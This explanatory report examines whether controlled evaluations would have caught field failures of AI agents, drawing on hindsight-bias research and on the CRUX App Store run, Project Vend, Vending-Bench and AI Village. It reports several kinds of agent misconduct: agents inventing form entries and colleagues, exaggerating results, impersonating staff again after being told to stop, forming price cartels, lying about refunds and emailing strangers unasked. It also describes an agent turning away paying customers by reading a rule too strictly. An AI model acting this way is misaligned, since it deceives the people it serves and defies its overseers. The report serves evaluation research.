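# Would controlled tests have caught it? Hindsight bias and the field failures of AI agents

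## The objection, and why knowing the outcome distorts it

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as answer. The software around it, called a scaffold, gives it tools, a memory and standing instructions, so it can read email, run commands or fill in web forms for hours or days. Developers test agents before release and outside researchers test them afterwards, mostly in simulated settings. Agents still do unwanted things that people first discover through real use, or through experiments with real people, accounts or services. This report calls these field failures. When one becomes public, critics often object that a cheap controlled test would have shown the same thing. This objection is sometimes right, but it is very easy to make once everyone knows what the failure was.

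*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was given the job of building a simple iPhone app and getting it into Apple's App Store. In this first experiment of the CRUX project, the agent was Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 running in a scaffold named OpenClaw, with its own virtual Mac, email address and developer account. In about 45 minutes it wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app, which Apple approved ten days later. One of the forms asked for a phone number, and the agent made up a plausible one from the range reserved for fiction instead of asking the researchers. It did ask for help at another point in the run, when it could not find its login credentials. The researchers checked on its progress every day but discovered the invented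 number only when they went through the logs.

A critic can say that the App Store had nothing to do with the agent making up a phone number. On this view, an agent given a form with a phone field in any sandbox, an isolated environment without live services, will do the same thing for a few cents, and no Apple reviewer will read a false number. This may be right, but the people who find it convincing already know about the phone number.

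### What each kind of test can do

In a controlled evaluation, the tester sets the tasks, environment and scoring in advance, usually in a sandbox or a simulation. An open-world experiment is a long, loosely specified run of an agent among real people or services, and researchers study it mainly by reading the agent's logs. Kapoor and colleagues, who use the term "open-world evaluation", treat the difference as a matter of degree. They consider how live the setting is, how long the task would take a person, how few tasks there are, how freely humans may step in, and how far the findings rest on logs instead of a single score. Some of the projects on their list ran in sandboxes, including one in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler from scratch.

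The case for controlled evaluations is strong, and Kapoor and colleagues concede most of it. A tester can run the same task hundreds of times and on several models. Open-world runs are hard to repeat exactly, and they cannot rank models, because two runs of one agent may differ more than two agents do. The internet also changes, so an experiment repeated a year later would run under different conditions. The agent invented the phone number in a single run, so nobody can tell whether it would do the same thing half the time or once in two hundred runs. Sandboxed tests also avoid burdening outsiders. The CRUX team stopped its two rehearsals short of submission to avoid adding to Apple's review queue, and it warned Apple four weeks before going public.

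Automatic scoring, however, requires a precisely specified task, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers can train an agent for any task specified that precisely. Sandboxes also leave out much of what complicates real work, such as vague instructions and systems the agent does not control. And a score covers only what its designer thought to record. The CRUX team cared most about whether Apple published the app, and by that measure the run with the false phone number was a success. On risk, the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, similarly concludes that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave once people use it, in part because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

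None of this settles who is right about the phone number, because how good controlled evaluations are in general doesn't determine whether they would have caught this particular failure.

### Three claims in one sentence

"The lab would have caught it" runs together three claims that need different evidence.

- *Reproducible*: someone can build a controlled evaluation in which the failure occurs.
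- *Findable*: a tester who did not know of the failure, searching at reasonable cost, would have come across it.
- *Tested in practice*: the testers of the day, with the budgets and habits they had, would in fact have run that test.

A sandbox test could almost certainly reproduce the invented phone number, but its builder would have to create the right conditions. The form needs a field for which the agent has no true answer. The agent probably also needs a reason not to ask for help. The CRUX team had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for human help, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves suspect that this encouraged the invention. The scoring has to check whether each entry is true, because a check that the form went through would pass the false number, just as Apple did. Each of these is trivial to add for someone who knows what the test is for.

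A tester in early 2026 did not know. The job had dozens of places where an agent might go wrong: signing certificates, screenshots, the privacy policy, compliance questionnaires, letters from reviewers, two-factor logins. In each of them it might fail in several ways, and the phone field would not have stood out. What it costs to find a failure when one does not know which scenario produces it is the search cost, and it can be large even where the finished test costs a few cents. (Researchers can estimate it, with arithmetic and with testers who have not heard of the failure.)

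Whether the testers of the day would have run the test depends on people and money. The CRUX team's experience is one modest data point. They rehearsed twice, fixed several defects they found, watched the main run daily, and learned of the phone number only afterwards. This does not prove that a determined search would have failed, because the rehearsals were meant to find faults in the scaffold rather than dishonest form-filling. It does show that careful people who had every opportunity to look for the problem were looking at other things.

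When someone designs a controlled test after hearing of a failure, and the test then shows that failure, the result establishes only that the failure is reproducible. Roese and Vohs (2012) open *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the psychological research, with a similar case involving medical malpractice. A physician looks at an X-ray that appears normal and finds no tumour. A later X-ray shows the tumour plainly, and a second physician, who has seen the later X-ray, testifies that the first should have found it. Many legal systems try to guard against this by judging defendants only on what they could reasonably have known at the time, but Roese and Vohs cite several studies in which people failed to apply that standard when asked to.

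### The experiments

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable after learning that it happened. Fischhoff measured it in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper) using short accounts of historical events and clinical cases. One account, about 150 words long, described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Students in Israel read it and gave a probability to each of four endings: British victory, Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence that stated one of the endings as fact, with a different ending for each group, so three of the four were told something false.

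Students who had read no report of the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8 percent on average, compared with 57.2 percent among students who had read that the British won. False reports also raised the estimates. Students who believed a report that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4 percent, compared with 21.3 percent among students without a report. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in all 24, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The less likely an outcome had looked beforehand, the more a report of it raised its estimated probability.

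The report also changed how relevant students thought particular facts were. According to one line in the account, British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students without a report rated this line 4.28, and students who believed that the British had won rated it 5.78.

Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have done without the report. They barely managed it, and still rated the reported ending 9.2 points too high. Another 94 students had to guess what other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who had a report to ignore put the reported ending 8.7 points higher than those who had no report. A critic who decides what last year's testers would have thought of is doing nearly the same task while also knowing the outcome, and nothing in Fischhoff's results suggests that the critic would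 notice the bias.

Fischhoff recognized the reply that people who learn an outcome have learned something and ought to change their minds. If four near-identical wars had split evenly and a fifth went to the Gurkhas, a sensible judge would raise the odds of a Gurkha victory. Roese and Vohs argue that knowledge of an outcome belongs in decisions about what to do next, but misleads when people use it to grade those who had to decide without it. An evaluator who adds a form with a missing phone number to next month's tests is therefore learning from CRUX, but would need an argument other than the known outcome to fault last year's tests for lacking that form.

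The effect extends to research results, which are mostly what the objection is about. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff began a 1977 paper with an observer who finds a study's results highly predictable and concludes that "the study need not have been conducted". The complaint about open-world experiments is almost identical. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes how Slovic and Fischhoff tested this reaction. All participants read the designs of several experiments. One group also saw the results, while another considered the same results only as possibilities. The group that saw the results found them less surprising and thought they were more likely to hold up if the experiment were repeated.

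### How large the effect is

Psychologists usually express the size of such an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) pooled 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* and found a mean *d* of 0.39. If answers follow a bell curve, about 65 percent of people who know an outcome rate it as more predictable than people who don't know it do on average. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) had pooled 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* and called the overall effect small, with a correlation of 0.17, which converts to a *d* of about 0.35.

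Recent replications have had mixed results. The open-science group FORRT keeps a register of them, and its *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* page lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore what they know, with 890 participants, and found a *d* of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran a preregistered replication of the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled *d* of 0.12. Pinto (2024) also found nothing significant. The effect on research results was replicated in the one attempt listed on FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* page, in which Chen and colleagues found a *d* of 0.40 with 608 participants. But Munnich and colleagues ran two experiments of their own, with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students,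 and found little sign of hindsight bias about published findings.

So hindsight bias is real on average, but it is modest and can't be counted on to appear in any one setting. Pointing to it does not refute the objection. A shift of ten percentage points does not make an unforeseeable event look certain, and plenty of failures that look obvious afterwards were obvious before. But the experiments do show that a failure seeming predictable now is weak evidence that it was predictable then, because it would tend to seem predictable either way.

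Hindsight bias may be stronger than average when people judge the failures of AI agents, though this is an extrapolation. Roese and Vohs report that better stories produce more bias, and a field failure usually reaches the public as a story, with a culprit and a sequence of screenshots. In one experiment they describe, an animated reconstruction of a road accident produced more than twice as much bias as text and diagrams did. The bias also grows over time. Expertise doesn't reliably prevent it. It seems to help people who get quick, clear feedback on their predictions, such as weather forecasters, but an evaluator rarely finds out what an unrun test would have shown.

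### What helps, and what does not

Telling people about hindsight bias does not cure it. *I knew it all along* recounts that in 1977 Fischhoff explained the bias to participants and instructed them to avoid it, but it persisted. His 2025 retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, also reports "no discernible effect" from warnings.

Making people explain how things could have gone the other way does reduce hindsight bias, but only partly. Roese and Vohs describe a study in which physicians read a patient's symptoms and several competing diagnoses, then learned which diagnosis was correct. Those who had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true showed less hindsight bias, but still some. Slovic and Fischhoff got a similar partial improvement by asking people how an experiment might have produced the opposite result. Munnich and colleagues had every participant explain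 an alternative outcome before rating anything, and they suspect this is why they found so little bias.

The exercise has to stay short. In a study that Munnich and colleagues cite, people who listed two thoughts about how the Gurkha war might have ended differently rated a different ending as more likely. People who had to list ten found the task hard, took the difficulty as a sign that a different ending was far-fetched, and rated it less likely. Roese and Vohs recommend two or three alternatives at most. For the phone number, that means asking the critic to explain why the agent might well have stopped to ask for a number, as it did with the credentials, or left the field blank. Both are easy to imagine, and a tester who expected either would have had little reason to check the field.

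A different remedy is to write predictions down in advance. Many scientists hope that preregistration, a public record of hypotheses and methods made before the data come in, will protect them from hindsight bias. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports the first direct test of this, in which Blank and colleagues (2026) asked 351 researchers presenting conference posters how expected their results had been. Those who had preregistered gave much the same answers as those who had not (a correlation of −0.01). Writing a prediction down may therefore not change how expected the result feels to the person who made it, but it still lets somebody else check what was predicted.

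### Two neighbouring errors

Outcome bias is easy to confuse with hindsight bias. It means judging how good a decision was by its result, whereas hindsight bias means misjudging how likely the result was. Suppose two teams let an agent fill in forms without a sandbox test, and both agents invent a phone number. One number is fictional, as in CRUX, and nothing happens. The other belongs to a stranger, who gets calls from Apple for a week. Both teams made the same decision with the same information. An observer who thinks the second team was more careless shows outcome bias, even if he agrees that the odds of this happening to the stranger were one in a thousand. If he thinks the calls were bound to come, he shows hindsight bias too. The two biases tend to occur together in arguments over agents, since people mostly argue about failures that did some damage.

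The opposite error is to call a foreseeable failure unforeseeable. A developer whose agent has misbehaved has a strong incentive to say that nobody could have seen it coming, because people are blamed less for a surprise than for an oversight. Researchers who run open-world experiments have a similar but weaker incentive, since their method looks more valuable if no sandbox could have found what they found. Roese and Vohs include the wish to escape blame among the motives that affect how predictable people think an event was. This argument rests on incentives, not on measurements of AI companies, and Christensen-Szalanski and Willham took the pattern in their data to mean that motives matter less than ordinary thinking does. Still, the argument is enough to deny developers the benefit of the doubt. Fischhoff is often quoted for saying that it is unfair to castigate people who err in fallible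 systems, but he added the condition that one has to admit the system is fallible and then do something to improve it.

### Four grades of evidence

If we can trust neither the critic's sense that a failure was obvious nor the developer's claim to have been surprised, their memories of what they expected won't settle the question. Early in 1972, shortly before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate how likely various events on the trips were. Weeks or months later, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. Roese and Vohs describe a later experiment in which people recalled quite accurately how their confidence in an outcome had risen, but placed each rise earlier than it had occurred, so people who say "We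 all knew this by last spring" may have become confident later than that.

That leaves documents with dates on them. They come in four grades, which support different parts of the objection.

| Grade | What it is | What it would look like for the phone number | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier lab result | A controlled evaluation, published before the field failure, that showed the same behaviour | A sandbox test from 2025 in which agents filled gaps in official forms with invented details | Reproducible and findable, since somebody found it; tested in practice only if developers were using such a test |
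| Specific written prediction | A dated text that named the behaviour and its circumstances closely enough to have been wrong | "An agent that loses credit for asking questions will invent contact details" | Findable, since a tester would have known where to look |
| General warning | A dated text that named only a broad kind of trouble | "Agents may take harmful actions" | Very little, since almost any failure would fit it |
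| Reproduction after the fact | A controlled test that shows the failure but was designed by people who already knew of it | A form with a phone field, built after reading about CRUX | Reproducible |

The hard cases are those on the border between grades, and most depend on what counts as "the same behaviour". An earlier test in which a model made up the result of a calculation is similar to the phone number case but not the same, because the test involved no form, no outside party who would rely on the answer, and no person the model could have asked. If "the same" is read loosely enough, every failure has an earlier lab result, and the grade no longer distinguishes one failure from another.

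Hindsight also affects the search for precedents, because the person searching already knows which failure to look for. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the American surprise at Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear". Before the event, it sits among many other signals that point elsewhere. A warning in a paper published a year before an agent's failure can be just as hard to pick out. A tester could have acted on a list of three possible failures, but with a list of sixty would still have had to choose which to test for.

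## Anthropic's AI shopkeeper and the simulation that came before it

In spring 2025, an AI agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It lost money, and over two days it came to claim that it was human. Andon Labs, which built the shop with Anthropic, had published a simulation of nearly the same business in February 2025, and agents had broken down in it in similar ways. This is the clearest earlier lab result for any of the seven cases, and it gives critics of open-world experiments a good argument.

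### The simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a simulation in which an AI agent runs a vending machine business. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day to keep the machine at its location, and has to find wholesalers, order stock, fill the machine and set prices. It sees only the latest 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, so it has tools for keeping notes. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The main score is the total value of the business's cash and unsold stock at the end.

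The simulation uses another language model, GPT-4o, to write suppliers' emails and a formula to calculate customers' purchases. When the agent emails a wholesaler, GPT-4o replies using facts about the real firm. GPT-4o also sets three numbers once for each product: a reference price, a normal level of sales, and how sharply demand falls as the price rises. Every simulated day, the program compares the agent's price with the reference price and raises or lowers sales accordingly. It then adjusts for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety on offer, and adds random noise. The agent learns each morning what it sold, but never receives messages from customers.

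Most runs of the simulation used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours. Backlund and Petersson report five runs for each of nine models. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run it sold nothing, and every model had runs in which its behavior broke down.

Most of these breakdowns began with the same small mistake. A wholesaler's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent acted as if the goods had already arrived, although they might come later in the day. It tried to fill the machine and failed. The agent then tried to solve a problem that did not exist, when a person would have waited or checked again.

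In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, about 18 simulated days, the agent searched for a support team and wrote to an executive team, neither of which existed, and announced that it was closing the business. The simulation had no way to close a business, so it kept charging the $2 fee. The agent tried to report this to the FBI as "an ongoing automated cyber financial crime". When automatic messages told it to carry on, it refused, saying that the business was dead and only the police could deal with the matter. In a run with a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the agent accused a supplier of keeping its money, although the goods had arrived. It wrote every day and shortened its deadline before legal action from 30 days to one second.

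Backlund and Petersson found little relation between when an agent's limited memory filled up and when it broke down (a correlation of 0.17 across the nine models). Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 simulated days after its memory was full. Testers therefore had no obvious faster way to find the failures than to let the runs continue and read the logs.

### The shop in the office

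For the first phase of Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic set up a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. *Project Vend* (Willison, 2025) quotes part of its instructions, which told it that it owned a vending machine, should generate profits, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The customers were Anthropic employees, who could message Claudius on Slack.

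Anthropic's June 2025 account describes many ordinary business mistakes. Customers paid through Venmo, but for a time the agent told them to send money to an account it had made up. Employees became interested in tungsten cubes, and the agent quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. The steepest drop in the shop's value came from a large purchase of metal cubes that the agent then sold at a loss. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. The cans cost $15 online, but the agent only promised to keep the request in mind.

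Employees also persuaded the agent to issue discount codes, then to lower prices it had already quoted, and sometimes to give items away, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered an employee discount when 99 percent of its customers were employees. The agent called this an excellent point. It later announced a plan to eliminate discount codes but was offering them again within days.

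On the afternoon of 31 March, the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon The Simpsons. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, and the agent tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

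The date, 1 April, gave the agent a way out. Its notes recorded a meeting with security, also imaginary, at which it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. The agent gave this explanation to its puzzled customers and went back to selling snacks. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or why it ended.

### What the simulation had shown

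| Failure in the shop | Nearest thing in Vending-Bench | Earlier lab result? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented colleague and meeting | Orders treated as delivered before they arrived; letters to a support team that did not exist | Yes, if the behaviour is "false beliefs about the business" |
| Invented payment account | None; the agent never had to tell customers where to pay | Only on the same broad reading |
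| Alarmed emails to security | Alarmed emails to the FBI | Yes |
| Claim to have a body | A human name under some letters; a run narrated as a story | No |
| Sales below cost | GPT-4o mini setting prices too low for the business to grow much | Partly |
| Discounts and gifts under pressure | None; customers could not speak | No |

The escalation was closely similar in both settings. The agent held a false belief about its business, ran into evidence against it, and appealed to an authority instead of dropping the belief. Backlund and Petersson wrote in their conclusion that agents typically misread the state of the business and then go off in loops or abandon the task. Anyone who read that in March 2025 had good reason to expect similar trouble in a real shop. Andon Labs had found and published this problem, and went ahead because the purpose of the experiment was to watch a real shop.

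The claim to have a body is different. A search of the simulation's logs for precedents turns up two near misses. Claude 3.5 Haiku signed its threats "John Johnson", and Gemini 2.0 Flash, after giving up on the business in one run, began a story about itself in which it sighed and stared into the void. But business letters normally end with a name, Gemini's story was about an agent made of code, and neither model offered to appear in person. These passages look like precursors mainly to readers who already know what happened on 1 April.

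More runs might have produced a real precedent. If one run in twenty led to such a claim, five runs of a model would have had only a 23 percent chance of producing one. Backlund and Petersson also published excerpts rather than whole logs, so a closer precedent may have gone unreported. However, the simulation gave the agent little occasion to make the claim, because nobody in it asked who would deliver the goods.

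The shop was itself partly a simulation. Its email tool could not send real mail, so the messages to Anthropic's security team, like the ones to the FBI, were never actually sent. Andon Labs also played the wholesaler, without telling the agent. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview with the two founders, Axel Backlund recalled that they had used almost exactly the Vending-Bench code and replaced simulated parts such as the sales. Lukas Petersson said the first version took about three days.

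This makes the two unusually easy to compare. The largest change was that customers had become people who could talk, and most of the failures without a clear precedent arose in conversation with them. The model had changed as well, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the simulation fell short because it had no customers the agent could talk to. Adding them could have exposed these failures without real mail or real wholesalers.

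### Would talking customers have been enough?

A critic can fairly answer that customers who talk would have been easy to think of and easy to add to the simulation. Researchers had been writing for years about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. GPT-4o already played the wholesalers in Vending-Bench and could have played customers too.

This argument is convincing for the discounts. Employees repeatedly talked the agent into giving them, so the failure was common, and a simulated customer who asked for money off would probably have succeeded in the first few runs. The difficulty in finding the failure was almost entirely in thinking to include such a customer.

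The founders apparently did not expect trouble from customers. In the interview, Backlund said they had expected the agent to study its sales figures, buy more of the snacks that sold well and try new ones. They hadn't designed the shop to take orders, and the requests for odd speciality goods surprised them. He was recalling this more than a year later, and the interview contains at least two errors. Petersson misidentified the shop's model as Sonnet 3.5, and Backlund gave overfull memory as more or less the main lesson of Vending-Bench, although their own paper had argued against that explanation. But the simulation's design supports Backlund's account of what they expected. They had built suppliers who answered letters and customers who could not write any, which would be an odd choice for people who expected trouble from customers.

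So the discounts were reproducible, and testers at the time could very probably have found them, but they did not look. Existing knowledge of sycophancy provided only a general warning. Backlund and Petersson's paper contains no specific prediction such as "a shop agent will give a discount to anyone who asks twice."

Simulated customers would have been worse at reproducing the tricks that real ones devised. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* covers seven vending machines that the company had installed by then in the offices of AI and related companies. At one of them, people noticed that the agent saw only the display names of Slack users, so they copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded the agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person had to approve purchases. Later, when the agent in Anthropic's office held a vote on a name for a new colleague,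 a customer convinced it that Tim Cook had pledged the vote of every Apple employee. Petersson remembers the suggestion receiving 164,000 votes.

GPT-4o seems unlikely to have invented these tricks when told to play a customer, although a tester who told it to play a swindler might have elicited some of them. Backlund's explanation was that "humans are just out of distribution", meaning that they do things unlike anything in the simulation. He was talking about people who work at an AI company and enjoy breaking its products, so ordinary customers may not try as much.

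In a single sentence, Andon Labs wrote that better foresight could easily have prevented the MacBook trick and that finding every security flaw before deployment is difficult. Critics tend to make only the first point.

Once the company knew what the simulation lacked, it added some of those features. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a successor that draws on lessons from real deployments and includes adversarial suppliers. By 2026 the simulation also had customers who wrote in to demand refunds.

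Andon Labs has since started to recreate real situations as repeatable tests. Petersson (2026) gives an example from AI-run radio stations in a conference talk also titled *Vending-Bench*. A listener asked a station run by Google's Gemini for the song "Erika", and the agent played it, then apologised on air when listeners explained that it was a marching song of the Nazi-era German army. The company replayed the request 25 times to each of several models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90 percent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused.

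That is a far better measurement than one embarrassing broadcast, and presumably cheap, but the people who ran it were reproducing a known failure and already knew which song to request.

### Failures that came back

If the main difficulty had been finding these failures, they should have become rare after Anthropic and Andon Labs described them publicly. Some did. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on the shop's second phase, describes giving the agent newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5), better tools, and instructions to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The agent could also now always see what it had paid for each item. Weeks at a loss largely disappeared.

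The agent remained too eager to please. Anthropic gave it a boss, a second agent named Seymour Cash, to impose financial discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model and shared its weaknesses. Anthropic adds that employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals, so part of the fall in discounts may not have come from the changes. When the company let Wall Street Journal reporters try the shop, they too found ways to get things for free.

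Anthropic had deliberately added no new defences against manipulation, so this isn't evidence that the manipulation couldn't have been prevented. But the agreeableness extended beyond one shop. In August 2025 Andon Labs called all its agents "very sycophantic" and reported that they commonly gave discounts after explicit instructions not to. One agent held a happy hour when everything cost $1, and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. By its own estimate, it had taken $40 for goods that would cost about $493,000.

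The false beliefs and the alarm also returned. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 falsely insisted, under repeated questioning, that it had a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, and gave a name and a list of settings for it. Another, on the smaller model gpt-oss-20b, invented a pricing team and, when asked, gave four names for its members. After Andon Labs staff were slow to handle some refunds, an agent in the role of chief executive wrote in capital letters in its reasoning about a nuclear payment apocalypse. This was the same kind of breakdown as in the FBI run, but with a newer model and real customers waiting for refunds.

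The most literal recurrence of a known failure happened at a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm in 2026 with human baristas and an AI manager called Mona. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, the agent posed as Andon Labs employees in emails to the alcohol licensing department because it expected officials to answer a human name faster. After the company told it to stop, it did so again under another colleague's name.

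The café's customers also fooled the agent easily. One wrote that he had been given a 99 percent discount and asked how to use it, and the agent, then running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, told him to mention it at the till. Petersson cites such incidents as part of the reason for replacing the model with GPT-5.5, which was much harder to fool. GPT-5.5 also turned down an influencer who offered publicity in return for something free, though Petersson thought the deal might have been worth taking.

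That refusal suggests one reason known failures persist. Customers exploit the same willingness that makes an agent useful to them, and a developer who reduces it may make the agent worse in another way. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training its models to be helpful. More recent Claude models in the simulation have had nearly the opposite fault. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a simulated customer a $3.50 refund, went back and forth over whether to pay it, and never did.

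Price-fixing has followed a similar course, and in this case a controlled evaluation caught it early and repeatedly. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all formed price cartels and lied about refunds. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and no longer lied about refunds. It also made less money than Opus 4.7. Petersson linked the drop to Anthropic's decision to remove a part of training meant to build business skills, but nobody has tested that explanation in isolation.

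The improvement did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the next model lied to a supplier about a competing quote and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began coordinating prices after learning that their machines would compete on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

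These results need some caution because models may treat simulated customers differently from real ones. In one run, Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment since the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A model that forms a cartel in Vending-Bench might therefore be less likely to do so in a real market, or Claude Fable 5 might have been using the simulation as a convenient excuse.

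In its most recent experiment, on 30 November 2026, Andon Labs gave three models five real online businesses each, with $1,000 and a bank account for every business, and let them run for 77 hours. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least by selling nothing, and it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Gemini 4 Neon promised customers things it did not have and twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, much as the CRUX agent had made up a phone number for Apple. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date, which it called "a false statement about identity". Five businesses per model are too few to show how often a model would invent an entry or refuse to, but by then a test for invented form entries was an obvious one to run, and Gemini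 4 Neon would have failed it.

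## The AI Village's unsolicited emails and a warning in its own records

The organisers of the AI Village had their own agents' past behaviour to learn from, much as Andon Labs had a simulation before it opened its shop. In October and November 2025 the agents tried to email hundreds of strangers, and the organisers published an account of it. A month later the organisers gave the agents a new goal and left them free to send email, and the agents spent Christmas week emailing thanks to strangers.

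### How the Village works

Sage, a small non-profit, runs the AI Village through its project AI Digest. Each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access, and a Google account with an email address, and they all share a group chat. The organisers set a new goal every one to four weeks and mostly leave the agents alone. AI Digest's timeline starts on 2 April 2025, when four agents began working two hours a day to raise money for charity. By December there were about ten agents, running for four hours or more a day.

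The agents click through Gmail much as a person would. After 40 actions, an agent writes what it considers important into a memory file and starts its next session from that file. Kozobarich points out in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that this process preserves conclusions better than the doubts attached to them.

In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, a review of the project's first nine months, Shoshannah Tekofsky of AI Digest calls what happened there "existence proofs" rather than measurements, because the project has only one copy of each model, with one accumulated memory.

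### Three hundred emails in the autumn

On 20 October, Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the Village, told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. They built a web page that helps people check which benefits they qualify for, and planned to promote it on Reddit, which blocked them on 28 October. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then called for a switch to emailing charities, and by the end of that day the agents had written to more than 50 organisations, according to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025).

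One charity, Heifer International, sent polite rejections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it, and the agents exaggerated the claim as they repeated it. Claude Opus 4.1 had a note of the rejection in its memory file but was soon writing that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

In November the agents' goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game, which they promoted in the same way. According to AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*, they sent 120 to 150 emails to recipients including games journalists, schools and the wellness programmes of healthcare companies.

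The organisers published their account on 21 November. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, reported that over two weeks four Claude models had attempted about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained errors or inventions. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. (The agents themselves recorded that none of 60 emails to healthcare addresses bounced, so more may have arrived, though an email that doesn't bounce hasn't necessarily found a reader.)

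Tekofsky wanted to know whether the agents were lying, and searched their reasoning for any stated intent to deceive. She mentioned unwanted contact only in passing. In the post's original wording, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted a month later, she wrote that the agents' fancifulness luckily "protects us as well", because emails to invented addresses went astray. But the post did not propose any limit on sending emails, and the organisers did not introduce one.

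### A week of kindness

On 22 December Binksmith asked the agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week, for a variety of people. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

The agents mostly counted sent emails instead. Under a procedure called "Law M", they waited for Gmail's confirmation and then checked that the Sent folder had gained one message. GPT-5.2 thanked the Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches computing skills to researchers, and told the team that no reply was needed, so this act was unlikely to meet Binksmith's condition. On the first day, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 emails and Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11. The tally of acts was 118 on Christmas Eve and 157 on Christmas Day, but AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) mentions one confirmed warm reply, from a chair-caning business in Canada. These figures come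 from a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AI Digest warns may contain mistakes.

One of the Christmas Day emails went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go and the text encoding UTF-8. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed the episode from the Village's logs. Claude Opus 4.5 had found that adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub reveals the author's email address, and it used this to get Pike's. It took several short sessions to fill in the message and send it, then recorded the act as complete and started looking for its next recipient.

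Pike published the email with a furious, profane response. Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, answered a similar note from Claude Haiku 4.5 with *Thanks AI!*, a sarcastic thank-you letter to the AI industry. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, wrote only "Stop." The JavaScript developer Dan Abramov told the agents that spamming people was not a kindness.

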